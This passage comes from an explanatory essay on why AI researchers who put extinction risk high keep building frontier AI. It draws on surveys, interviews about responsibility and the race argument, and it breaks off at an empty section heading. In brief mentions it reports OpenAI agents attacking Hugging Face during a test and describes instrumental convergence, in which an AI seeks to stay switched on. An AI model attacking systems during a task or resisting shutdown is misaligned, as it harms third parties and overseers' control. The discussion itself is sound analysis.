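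These estimates differ by a factor of more than twenty, largely because they count different things. The British respondents could report any departure during their careers, whether quiet or public. The Google figure covers about six months and includes only people who publicly explained why they left.

The share of researchers who would leave is probably at most half of the 31%, and the share who would leave and publicly say why is probably around 1%. Both estimates are judgements from poor data, and they concern military work. There is no equivalent survey figure for capabilities work.

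Public refusals of that work have been rare, judging by the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier". Of the 867 people who signed by name on the first day, at least two (about 0.2%), Coxon and O'Callahan, had resigned over the pace of AI by early October. Even if ten others had left quietly for every one who spoke out, the total would be about 2.5%. The low rate doesn't show that the signatories broke their word, because they had not promised to resign and many of them thought their work was worth doing.

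To measure the discount properly, someone would have to ask researchers what they would do about a particular project, then follow the same people after their employer assigned it to them. The result might still not apply a year later, because acting becomes more or less risky over time. Colleagues who see three people dismissed may become more cautious. On the other hand, some employees began to organise in the autumn of 2026, and Astral Codex Ten argues that an AI company could hardly risk firing a dozen leading researchers who went on strike together.

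Stated intentions can also underestimate how many researchers will resign. When Coxon started in the industry, his job felt much like any other mathematical research, and he thought he could leave the larger questions to other people. He became frightened only when he saw what the next models would likely be able to do. He took a new capabilities job in May 2026, so a survey that month would probably have recorded him as having no plans to resign.

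## Interviews about responsibility in daily work

Engineers interviewed about their work on much more ordinary AI systems also often leave the larger questions to other people, as Coxon did early on. They generally accept that AI can do harm, and many feel partly responsible for it, but they tend to think that preventing it is mainly a job for someone else, such as a client, a legislator or the next engineer to use their code.

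Interviews are useful for showing how people reach that conclusion. If a questionnaire lists developers, companies and governments, respondents can only choose among those three. Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, gave their interviewees no list and no definition of ethics. Some interviewees named the AI system itself, which questionnaires about responsibility rarely include.

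Researchers analyse interviews by transcribing them, labelling each relevant passage with a short description of its subject, and grouping similar labels into themes. They then reread the transcripts, merging or splitting themes until every relevant passage fits one, and a colleague often checks a sample of the labels. Orr and Davis agreed on all the passages they checked, which shows that they applied their labels consistently, but not whether the interviewees were frank.

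### Clients, users and machines

Orr and Davis interviewed 21 people who build AI in Australia, seven each from universities, the public sector and private companies. Their projects included government chatbots, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. All 21 considered ethics a critical part of their work. They assigned responsibility for it to legislators, employers, clients, users and machines, and a limited share to themselves.

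Many interviewees began with the law. One from the public sector said that an organisation first asks whether a project is legal, while the question of whether it is ethical is "so nebulous that it's nice to think about". An engineer can at least look up legal rules, but AI has developed faster than the rules for it, so someone who asks only whether a project is legal may find that nearly every project is allowed. Another interviewee valued regulation because it lets a chief executive do the right thing without having to defend it to shareholders.

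Interviewees also relied on their employers' principles, sometimes without knowing what they were. One described their company as "highly, highly ethical" but couldn't remember what its motto stood for.

On most other questions, the client made the final decision. One private-sector interviewee said their team would advise clients and refuse to break the law for them, but "ultimately, it's up to the client". Orr and Davis use "client" broadly, to include senior executives and the companies that fund academic research. Clients often can't tell what the engineers have done. Another interviewee said accountability never came up with clients because they didn't understand the algorithms well enough to ask.

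The client therefore has the power to decide while the engineer has the knowledge, so it can happen that nobody takes responsibility for a danger. Suppose a hospital orders software to shorten its waiting list, and the model does this by repeatedly postponing patients with rare diseases. The hospital's managers could forbid this but don't know it is happening, and the engineer knows but assumes the hospital's priorities are none of her business.

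Interviewees accepted responsibility for technical choices, and some worried about them. One said that engineers naively base trade-offs on their own experience and fail to see how those choices affect other people. Another mentioned having only an afternoon to improve a system that might have deserved a week.

Once a product was in use, interviewees passed much of the responsibility to its users. One compared an AI supplier with someone who makes a gun that a soldier later fires: "you just did your job and you made the tool." *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) reports that developers in industry also gave users the main responsibility, even when they themselves were committed to preventing harm. However, a respondent who worked on healthcare AI felt directly responsible for the well-being of some users. Feeling responsible may depend partly on being able to picture who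 could get hurt, which is difficult when a model has millions of users.

Interviewees assigned some responsibility to machines because a system that learns can behave in ways its designers didn't foresee. One imagined explaining a death caused by a medical system by saying that the team had done a proper safety analysis and had missed the fault only because the system was so complicated. That defence is reasonable if the team couldn't have known better. But engineers often know in advance that a system is unpredictable, and releasing it anyway is a decision about how much risk to accept. The defence would be weaker still for a researcher who had given AI a 10% chance of causing extinction, because she had already considered the danger.

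### How responsibility for one component moves on

Responsibility is especially easy to pass on when a component has no single purpose. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they almost always saw dealing with it as someone else's job, usually someone outside their own team.

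One of these engineers built demonstrations of machine translation from existing models and an open-source framework, a set of tools for building AI systems, and published them for others to use. Suppose a recruitment agency later buys a product based on his work and uses it to translate references, and the product calls every surgeon "he". A female surgeon then loses a job because her reference seems to describe someone else.

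The people who invented the methods used in the framework could say they had no particular use in mind. An academic in the study had developed a general procedure for improving machine learning models. He didn't work on this translation system, but his reasoning would apply to it. He called the possible uses "potentially endless" and said his only worry about them was "general ways in which you can abuse machine learning". Another interviewee compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer used the pipes as gun barrels.

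The translation engineer had chosen the framework but didn't take full responsibility for it because he hadn't written it. He was also making a demonstration rather than a finished service. Its viewers mostly cared about speed and accuracy, and he didn't expect anyone to check it for bias. He assumed that an engineer who built on the demonstration would know about bias and deal with it.

That engineer would work for whoever sold the finished service, and the translation engineer believed that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". The recruitment agency at the end of this imagined chain might know nothing about translation models, and could reasonably assume that at least one of the several respectable companies behind the product had tested it. A recruiter who read the reference could assume the same about the agency.

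Most of these people have a fair point. An academic can't foresee every use of a general method, and the engineer who builds the finished service knows more about its purpose. But each person relies on a guess about what the next one will do. Instead of guessing, the translation engineer could have written a short note about what he hadn't tested, and the seller could have asked him for one.

To Widder and Nafus, the interviewee seemed to be stating facts rather than making excuses. He had begun the interview by apologising that his "very simple" project would be of little use to research on ethics. Psychological explanations such as moral disengagement, Albert Bandura's name for the ways people avoid self-reproach while taking part in harm, may not fit his case, because someone who has never thought of a harm as his concern may have no self-reproach to avoid.

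### Why the next stage seems responsible

Widder and Nafus link this way of thinking to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside. Programmers have valued it since the 1970s because it lets them build large systems without any one person understanding everything. But the hidden details may include morally important ones. According to a summary on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website, modularity splits up the knowledge people would need to spot biased data or later misuse, which makes it harder for them to feel responsible.

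The people closest to the finished product have the most control over its use, but Widder and Nafus found that even they could pass responsibility on to others. A technical lead at a company that made virtual reality software for defence clients knew that flaws in the code would damage the company's reputation. But he was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers, because this allowed him to "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

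Teams within a single company divide up ethical work in much the same way. One interviewee said that he didn't spend time on responsible AI because nobody above him had told him to worry about it. Another talked to customers as part of his job but left ethics assessments to the software engineers, although he thought his knowledge of customers might be useful. Some teams gave the paperwork to contractors. A company can therefore assess every product without involving the people who know most about its dangers.

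The engineers weren't always happy about not knowing where their software was used. One didn't know whether the US Army used the framework they worked on, and wanted employers to tell staff where their software ended up.

Modularity can't be the whole explanation, because the same people could think about how their component was used when they had a reason to. One engineer on a general-purpose framework found it hard to deny a connection when people outside work asked about AI and killings by drones. Another said that his company had cancelled a contract after reports that the customer was using his team's framework unethically, and thought the risk to profits had forced the company to act. The code was still modular in both cases, so engineers who say they can't know how people use their work may sometimes mean that nobody has asked them to find out.

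An engineer can make a difference without full control over how a tool is used. One team in the study had built tools for detecting whether a picture contains a face, and it removed parts that would have made it too easy to identify the person. A determined customer could still train a model to identify people, but it would take more work. Similarly, a frontier developer can't stop every criminal from misusing its model, but it can make misuse harder.

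### What happens when engineers object

A lack of power is a separate problem from a lack of knowledge. *Responsible AI Practices*, a literature review by Ruster, lists four common barriers to responsible AI: modularity, a lack of power to act, organisational culture, and the belief that technology is neutral. An engineer who doesn't know how customers use her model needs information, but more information won't help if she already knows and her manager overrules her.

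Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, collected accounts from software engineers who had ethical concerns about their work. Between May and August 2022, 115 people answered their survey, and 21 of them also gave interviews. The most common concerns were about military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Respondents chose to take part because they had a concern, so these numbers don't measure how common each concern is among software engineers in general. The accounts are more useful for showing what happened after an engineer had a concern, which depended on how much of the business the engineer was questioning.

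| What the engineer objected to | Case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | An error in simulations of construction cranes | The company investigated and found a data entry mistake |
| A feature | Rounding map coordinates in a way that would deny some people insurance | The client dismissed the concern, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit |
| A whole product | Telecoms software that he suspected a government agency used for surveillance | He felt powerless because the product was already in use, and he worked less hard |
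| The company's purpose | Payday lending | He thought it was pointless to raise the issue |

The same engineer reported the crane error and objected to the insurance feature, so the difference is unlikely to come from his character or the way he complained. He had once lost belongings in a flood himself. In the insurance case, he even proposed a third answer for properties near a boundary, which would tell the insurer to check further, but the client told him she didn't care.

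The lender's employee said that objecting was "actually asking to shut down the business". Objections to capabilities work at a frontier developer are similar. If an engineer finds that a model reveals customers' passwords, her managers will probably thank her, because fixing the fault helps the company. If she says that the company shouldn't train a more capable model at all, she is asking it to give up its main product. A company could therefore reliably fix the safety problems its staff report and still leave its most worried employees feeling that nobody listens. Many of the concerns reported in Doteveryone's survey may have been ones that employers could fix without changing the business, which may help explain why 79% of the British technology workers who reported a concern were satisfied with the outcome.

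Some engineers avoided building systems they objected to on ethical grounds by giving practical reasons instead. A machine learning researcher feared that a system for identifying people from their faces would lead to bias and surveillance. He persuaded his managers to build one that only checks whether two pictures show the same person, by arguing that the team didn't have enough staff for the harder task. One of Widder and Nafus' interviewees worked on a team that a client had asked to track garment workers on video. She saw in the footage that the workers were there from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the system would report them for taking a break. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client lost interest.

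These quiet refusals can prevent harm at little risk to the people involved, but they hide the objection. The managers in the face recognition case learned that the team was short of staff, and might have returned to the original plan if they had hired more people.

Open refusal sometimes worked too. An engineer on hospital software told his manager that he would rather be fired than release a rushed update that might endanger patients, and management reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Quitting or declining work had mixed results. One contractor heard that his client had cancelled the project after he left. Another respondent turned down a contract, saw the company hire someone else, and concluded that it might have been more ethical to accept the work and do it badly.

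### How powerless engineers are

Money was the most obvious limit on what people felt able to do. Respondents mentioned families to support, high prices and medical conditions. Life insurance money from a parent's death made it easier for one of them to leave a job. An interviewee pointed out that Indian engineers in the United States on H-1B visas, which depend on having an employer, may have to leave the country if they can't quickly find another job. After one person raised a concern in the aid sector, a director told them that their contract ruled out dismissal but that their career in the sector was pretty much over.

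Respondents described hostile managers who discouraged complaints, but friendly managers could also make it harder to object, because some people found it awkward to confront a boss they liked. One interviewee said that working remotely helped because he felt less attached to his manager and cared less about his manager's opinion. People in a pleasant workplace may therefore object less often even when they have at least as much reason to. O'Callahan quit DeepMind even though he said he liked his colleagues there.

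Some scepticism is reasonable when well-paid engineers say they have no power. Many can find another job more easily than most workers, and one interviewee argued that this gives them a special duty to be difficult about ethics: "This work doesn't get done without us." People also have a motive to remember themselves as powerless, since it lessens their blame. Widder and colleagues heard only the engineers' side of each dispute, as the engineers remembered it.

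But visas, debts and threats of dismissal are specific obstacles, and participants are unlikely to have cited them all just to justify themselves. Objecting could be painful even for people who were free to leave. The engineer in the insurance case quit several jobs over ethical concerns and once vomited in the car park before work. People who have had that experience may be slower to raise another concern, or may choose not to look for one.

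Engineers may also have little power individually but much more as a group. One interviewee said that managers might stop a project if they feared losing a large share of their staff. Yet only one of the 21 interviewees raised the idea of using a union to pressure a company, and that person had tried to organise one alone. If engineers could do more by acting together, an engineer who can't change her company's plans alone may still have a duty to find out who agrees with her.

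### From ordinary harms to catastrophe

The concerns that Widder and colleagues list range from military drones to spam but don't include extinction. Widder's team collected answers in the summer of 2022, when many machine learning researchers were giving AI Impacts high estimates of extreme risk. The two studies asked different groups different questions. People describing an ethical concern about something they were asked to build naturally choose a harm they could recognise in the assignment, and engineers aren't assigned to build something that will cause human extinction.

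Interviews about automating AI research are closer to the subject, because many people fear that AI systems able to improve themselves could escape human control. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites two recent interview studies on this topic, one with eight researchers and one with five. Owen, who interviewed the eight, focused on what tasks AI research involves and when AI would be able to do them. Researchers can answer such questions in detail without considering whether they should help automate their own jobs.

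The studies of responsibility are also too small and too old to describe the people who now build the most capable models. Orr and Davis spoke to 21 practitioners in Australia before the end of 2019, and Widder and Nafus published their interviews with 27 people, all but one of them men, before the release of ChatGPT. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, a paper from November 2026, still cites Widder and Nafus when it warns that people may take responsibility only for the components they directly control. Widder and Nafus's explanation may well be right, but staff at frontier developers could have thought much more about catastrophe than a translation engineer did in 2022.

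Those staff would probably be as hard to interview as they are to survey. Even Orr and Davis' interviewees were often reluctant to give details of their work, because of legal restrictions and the risk to their careers. People also have reason to seem thoughtful when they talk to a researcher about ethics. Engineers in these studies still admitted that they had turned a blind eye or deliberately done bad work, but staff of a few well-known companies might be less candid.

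Some of the ways engineers pass on responsibility would apply to catastrophic misuse. If a terrorist used a model to make a weapon, the people who trained it could blame the terrorist, the company that sold him access or the team that was supposed to block such requests. They would have fewer people to blame if the model caused harm before anyone outside the company had used it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so there was no customer to blame.

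An engineer at a frontier developer could still pass responsibility to colleagues. Someone who trains models might leave dangerous behaviour to the safety team, whose members might trust managers not to release a model that fails their tests. Widder and Nafus mainly describe engineers whose work passes through several organisations, where nobody may be able to see the whole process. A frontier developer, by contrast, trains the model, tests it and decides when to release it. Its leaders can therefore find out whether each team is relying on another to prevent a disaster, and can't use a long supply chain as an excuse for not knowing.

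## Whether the people who state high risk are the people building AI

The question of why worried researchers keep building AI arises only if some of them do build it. Surveys of the whole field can't establish this, because they report how many researchers are worried but not how many of those work on frontier models.

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers. Of these, 400 put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, and 250 do capabilities work at frontier developers. The number who belong to both groups must lie between

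max(0, 400 + 250 − 1,000) = 0 and min(400, 250) = 250.

If the two groups don't overlap, the worried researchers are all professors, safety researchers or engineers at ordinary firms, and everyone who trains frontier models thinks the risk is lower. The field would then look inconsistent even though no individual researcher was. If all 250 frontier capabilities researchers are in the worried group, each of them is doing work that she thinks could well end in disaster. If worry and workplace were unrelated, about 100 people would be in both groups. But they probably are related, since people choose jobs partly because of what they believe about AI, and their jobs then influence their beliefs.

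Researchers who state high risk and researchers who do capabilities work are certain to overlap only if their shares of the field add up to more than 100%. They probably do if capabilities work includes all research that makes AI more capable, at any institution. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, 51% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. If 70% of respondents did capabilities work in this broad sense, which is a guess, at least 21% were in both groups. But overlap under this broad definition is much less troubling, because a researcher who improves a system for spotting plant diseases can think AI very dangerous and reasonably see no connection with her own project.

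### Workplace and prior thought

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found a median extinction estimate of 5% in both academia and industry. If the 250 frontier researchers in the example also had a median of 5%, at most about half of them could have answered 10% or more, so the maximum overlap would fall to about 125. The minimum would still be zero, because the median could be 5% even if none of them answered 10% or more.

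"Industry" also covers far more than frontier developers, and people in industry were underrepresented among the survey's respondents. Grace and colleagues compared random samples of respondents and non-respondents and found that the share working in industry was only 61% as large among respondents.

Staff of frontier developers may have higher estimates than industry researchers in general because they have probably thought more about the subject. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 9% on the extinction question, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. But people may also think about the subject because they are already worried, as Grace and colleagues point out about a similar result. That result is harder to trust because two of the published figures contradict each other. In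 one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, but in another, the same group's median for that outcome is 5%.

In the UCL survey, 77% of respondents were at universities or research organisations, so it narrows the range even less. Only about 126 people in the whole sample named existential risk as their greatest worry. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to name hype (7% against 4%) and slightly more likely to name jobs (9% against 7%), but they mention no such difference for existential risk.

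O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. In it, 77% prioritized systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing AGI. Some of those members may be very worried about the work of frontier developers, which they don't do themselves.

Groups with few AI builders can also state very high risks. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before an event about AI risk at Harvard University, the audience's median answer to nearly the same extinction question fell between 40% and 60%. Presumably few of them trained frontier models. They had chosen to attend and picked their answers from ranges, which may have raised the figure.

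### AI as a tool or an agent

Field's survey of AI experts provides some evidence that those who worry about catastrophic risk from AI are less likely to be the ones building it. Experts who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could simply turn off a system that misbehaved. They also wanted AGI sooner. Experts who expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves tended to be more concerned about catastrophe, and were more likely to be safety researchers and less likely to work as engineers.

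The table shows average agreement with three of Field's statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

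If staff at frontier developers were divided in the same way, with the worried staff trying to make AI safer and the others making it more capable, much of the gap would disappear, because both groups would be acting on their beliefs.

But the survey is too small to establish this. It included at most 18 people from industry and about ten safety researchers, most of whom came from a single fellowship programme. The two clusters are also patterns of correlation between answers, some fairly weak, so many experts must hold a mix of both views. On average, the industry respondents leaned towards thinking both that catastrophic risks were overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them.

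Many experts didn't know the arguments for extreme risk well. Field asked about instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. He writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it. In his results table, however, he reports that 63% had either never heard of it or heard of it but knew no more, so at least 37% had heard of it. The figures conflict, but either way, most experts could not have explained this basic idea in AI safety. A third knew at most the name of the alignment problem.

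The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with these ideas. Some engineers may therefore keep working on capabilities because they have never come across the argument that AI could cause human extinction. By late 2026, however, there can't have been many such engineers at frontier developers, where colleagues were arguing about extinction in public.

### What insiders say about their colleagues

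Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity after Coxon's resignation that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years. He added that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

If Marks is right, the gap is widest among the people with the most power to close it.

Grace and colleagues found no such pattern in the wider field. In 2023, 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 59% of those with more than 1,000 citations and 48% of those who had spent at least 20 years in their current field. Both findings could be true, because a senior employee may have seen test results for unreleased models that a highly cited professor may know nothing about. Some senior employees may also have joined early because they were already worried.

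Marks gives no figures, and a safety researcher probably hears more from worried colleagues than from unworried ones. The senior employees he refers to may also include heads of safety teams, who would be expected to be concerned.

Coxon was better placed to judge what capabilities researchers think, since he worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but were in a race to get there first. The share of capabilities researchers who are worried may therefore vary a great deal between companies. However, Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic and was explaining why he had just resigned in protest.

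### What a stated probability expresses

Even if a survey found 100 worried capabilities researchers, that would not prove that 100 people were acting against their beliefs. Many researchers distrust long theoretical arguments about unprecedented events, and may never consider extinction when they choose a project. When such a researcher has to give a probability on a questionnaire, she may write 10% because it sounds suitably cautious, and then not think about it again. On this view, she doesn't really believe the number she gave, so her work can't conflict with it.

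One result from the 2023 AI Impacts survey fits this view. The questionnaire described an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that advanced AI would give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Yet respondents generally did not think working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. Their concern evidently had little effect on what they thought researchers should work on. However, 57% thought the problem was harder than others in AI, so some may have sincerely cared about it but seen no useful way to begin.

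A respondent can also give a plausible number without judging the risk independently. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* warns that the models' answers probably echo their training data, which includes published surveys of experts. Researchers read about those surveys too, and someone who has often seen 10% in the news may repeat it. Later surveys would then partly measure how well known the earlier ones are.

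In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable. This is a good reason not to treat the percentages as scientific findings, but it doesn't show that the people who state them are insincere, since people often act on beliefs they can't test.

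A researcher may also give a number as an honest way of expressing ignorance. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, but that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade didn't seem unreasonable. Axios similarly reports that a figure of 10% inside an AI company can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. This makes the number less precise, but a researcher who has no idea whether the system she is building will kill everyone still has a strong reason to stop and find out.

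The main reply to the sceptical view is that some researchers repeat their estimates outside surveys and act on them. Hubinger wrote publicly that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill all humans, and his job is to make that less likely. Marks says he does safety research for the same reason. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the company's board and its safety committee in September 2026. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. The danger very likely plays some part in these people's decisions.

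Hubinger's post drew the common suspicion that such warnings are advertising, because it appeared weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, according to Axios. Coxon's account is some evidence against this. He said that executives who spoke in measured terms to the press expressed fear in private, where it would not have helped to sell anything. He didn't name them, so nobody else can check his claim.

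The reply therefore works for some individuals but can't be extended to everyone who gave a 10% estimate in a survey. Most of the people who have acted on their estimates without leaving the industry also work on safety, so their actions are poor evidence of what the same estimate means to a capabilities researcher.

### Named people and inferred groups

The table lists some people who have stated a high risk, together with their work. The estimates come mainly from Axios and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

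| Person | Stated risk | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 25% that things go "really, really badly" | Heads Anthropic |
| Elon Musk | As high as 20% | Heads xAI |
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% within a decade | Leads alignment science at Anthropic |
| Marcus Williams | Reportedly 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Works at OpenAI |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50%, with no date | Formerly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
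| Jacob Coxon | Could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic until he resigned |

The evidence is strongest for the heads of companies. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) observes that Altman, Amodei and Musk had mentioned risks of about 10–25% in interviews while their companies went on developing AI. They don't train the models themselves, but they have more control over that work than any engineer. Amodei's figure is for things going very badly, which may include outcomes short of extinction. He and Altman had become more cautious by September 2026, when Amodei called for slower development and Altman told his staff he was open to it, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article.

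The evidence is much thinner for the engineers and researchers who do the work. Unless Williams works on capabilities, the table includes no current employee who both does capabilities work and states a high risk. Coxon did both, but he resigned. Some people who work on pretraining signed "Pacing the Frontier", which suggests they were worried, but signatories were not asked for a probability.

We can therefore only infer that many such people exist. The inference is fairly good, because industry researchers gave the same median estimate as academics, people who had thought more about the subject gave higher estimates, and both Marks and Coxon describe worried colleagues. It would be surprising if there were almost no such people. But nobody has measured whether they make up a tenth of frontier capabilities researchers or more than half, and the share could well differ between OpenAI and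 Anthropic.

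## The reasons researchers give for continuing

AI developers continue despite the risk, Marks wrote in September 2026, partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing less responsible companies, which would abuse the technology or build it less safely. Three years earlier, Daniel Eth had written a longer list for the general public, *Given Extinction Worries, Why Don't AI Researchers Quit?* (2023). He said he wanted neither to defend the researchers nor to criticise them. In his account, a worried researcher may continue because she believes one or more of these things:

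- her own research isn't risky
- AGI is inevitable and more likely to go well if she is involved
- AGI is far enough away that she can keep working on AI for now
- science is worth doing for its own sake
- the benefits of AGI outweigh even a risk of extinction
- AI reduces other global dangers by more than it adds
- AGI is worth building even if it causes human extinction.

Later accounts often mention money and the feeling that one person can't change anything, neither of which is among Eth's seven reasons. No survey has counted how many researchers hold each belief, and people who explain themselves in public may choose the reasons that sound best. We can still ask what would have to be true for each reason to justify capabilities work.

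### Work that seems harmless or early

Many AI researchers probably do work that isn't dangerous. Someone who proves a theorem about decisions under uncertainty can believe there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction and still see no reason to stop, as long as frontier developers don't find a use for the theorem.

The same belief is harder to defend at a frontier developer, where losing even an engineer who only keeps the chips running would slow training.

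The belief that AGI is far away was more convincing in 2023 than it is now. A researcher who expects AGI in 2060 can work on AI today and reconsider in twenty years. But Hubinger's estimate is for the next decade, and Coxon fears the worst outcome by the end of this decade, so people who share their views can't use this reason. A researcher who plans to reconsider later would also have to recognise the right moment to stop and still be willing to. By then she may be managing a large team and have most of her savings in the company's shares.

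### Whether the benefits justify the risk

Amodei has promised a world without poverty or disease. NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It Is Still Intensifying* (2026) gives three main reasons why people keep building AI, and the first is the belief that such benefits outweigh the risk. That belief justifies continuing now only if waiting wouldn't bring the same benefits at a lower risk.

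Joe Carlsmith left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of its Claude models, and explained his decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in the double digits, and doesn't believe its medical and economic benefits currently justify anyone building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks it would be better to delay superintelligence for at least a few years while safety research advances, probably even for someone who cared only about people alive today.

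A rough calculation shows how he could be right. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 60 million more deaths. In a population of 8 billion, each percentage point of extinction risk represents 80 million expected deaths. Waiting a year would therefore save lives overall if it lowered the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points, say from 10% to 9%. A researcher who thinks a year of safety research would lower the risk by less than that could reasonably prefer to go ahead.

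Eth's list also includes the belief that AI reduces other dangers, such as pandemics. For someone who gives AI a 10% chance of causing extinction, this justifies continuing only if AI would remove at least ten percentage points of extinction risk from other sources, so she would have to think humanity was in very serious danger without it.

Even if the benefits are large enough, it isn't clear that researchers have the right to accept the risk on everyone's behalf. A patient can choose a dangerous operation for herself, but an engineer who helps build superintelligence imposes the risk on billions of people who have had no say. Carlsmith thinks private companies should not have the power to expose everyone alive to such a danger.

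A few prominent people have said they would accept extinction. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton asked whether it would be so bad if AI killed everyone, since humans need not be "the final form of intelligent life in the universe". Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Sutton seems to assume that greater intelligence leads to greater goodness. His position is at least consistent with building AI, but it gives the people who would die no reason to agree, and neither does devotion to science for its own sake.

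### If one company stops, another continues

Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to develop superintelligence is that someone else may develop it anyway. Coxon says his former colleagues reason this way too. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports him saying that researchers see the hazards clearly and continue because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

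For a company, this argument holds only if a rival would build a similar system about as soon and handle it worse, and if the company does not make its rivals hurry. Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024) questions the last condition. In the discussion below the essay, Ellen asks whether OpenAI's quick release of ChatGPT stopped Google from starting new AI projects.

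Ellen also points out that staff at three competing companies can all make the same argument. If the companies differ in how careful they are, staff at the most careful one are right that both rivals are worse, and staff at the middle one are right about one rival. The argument fails at the least careful company, because its more careful rivals would gain if it stopped. But its staff may not know that their company is the least careful, since they see its precautions more clearly than those of its rivals. Coxon told Axios that Anthropic sometimes seemed to have an "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead.

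Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that China is researchers' real reason for continuing. They write that researchers didn't mention China when OpenAI began, and that people who expected a disaster whoever won would at least have proposed an international treaty. This objection is weaker now than it was in 2025, because the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" have since asked for an international effort and Amodei has called for slower progress. Governments may not want to slow down, though. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that President Trump deflected questions about AI safety and stressed the importance of being ahead of China.

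The race resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by continuing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if they all stopped. Some philosophers think people in this situation should act as they would want everyone like them to act, and a company that followed this advice would stop. Carlsmith replies that the advice works only among people who reason in similar ways. Some developers say they will go ahead whatever anyone else does, so their choices are not tied to another company's restraint. He instead supports enforceable limits on all developers. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to build superintelligence with current knowledge.

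Cal Newport, a computer scientist, thinks the companies have more choice than the race argument suggests. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (2026), he writes that the dangerous systems are a narrow class of AI agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks. He claims that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing these agents with almost no effect on their expected revenue. He gives no figures, and the claim would be wrong if the companies expect to earn a lot from agents that work alone for long periods. Newport suspects that the companies continue because they believe superintelligence will either save the world or destroy it. He doubts that such agents could become superintelligent on their own, so he and Hubinger disagree about both the danger and what to do.

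"Someone else would do it" can also refer to the person who would take over an engineer's job. One commenter on *Do you work at an AI lab? Please quit* (2023), who put the chance of AI killing everyone at over 50%, argued against resigning because the replacement would probably be almost as good at capabilities research and care much less about the danger. Experimenters have tested similar reasoning in the laboratory, but whether it holds in the real world depends on who is available to hire.

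Salaries are some evidence that a researcher who quits can't always be easily replaced. Yudkowsky and Soares say that researchers at OpenAI earn six or seven figures, and a company is unlikely to pay someone a million dollars a year if it could easily find an equally good person for half as much. If the replacement comes from another frontier developer, that company also has a vacancy, and may fill it with somebody less able. One resignation could therefore slow the field slightly even if the job is filled within a week.

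### Influence from inside

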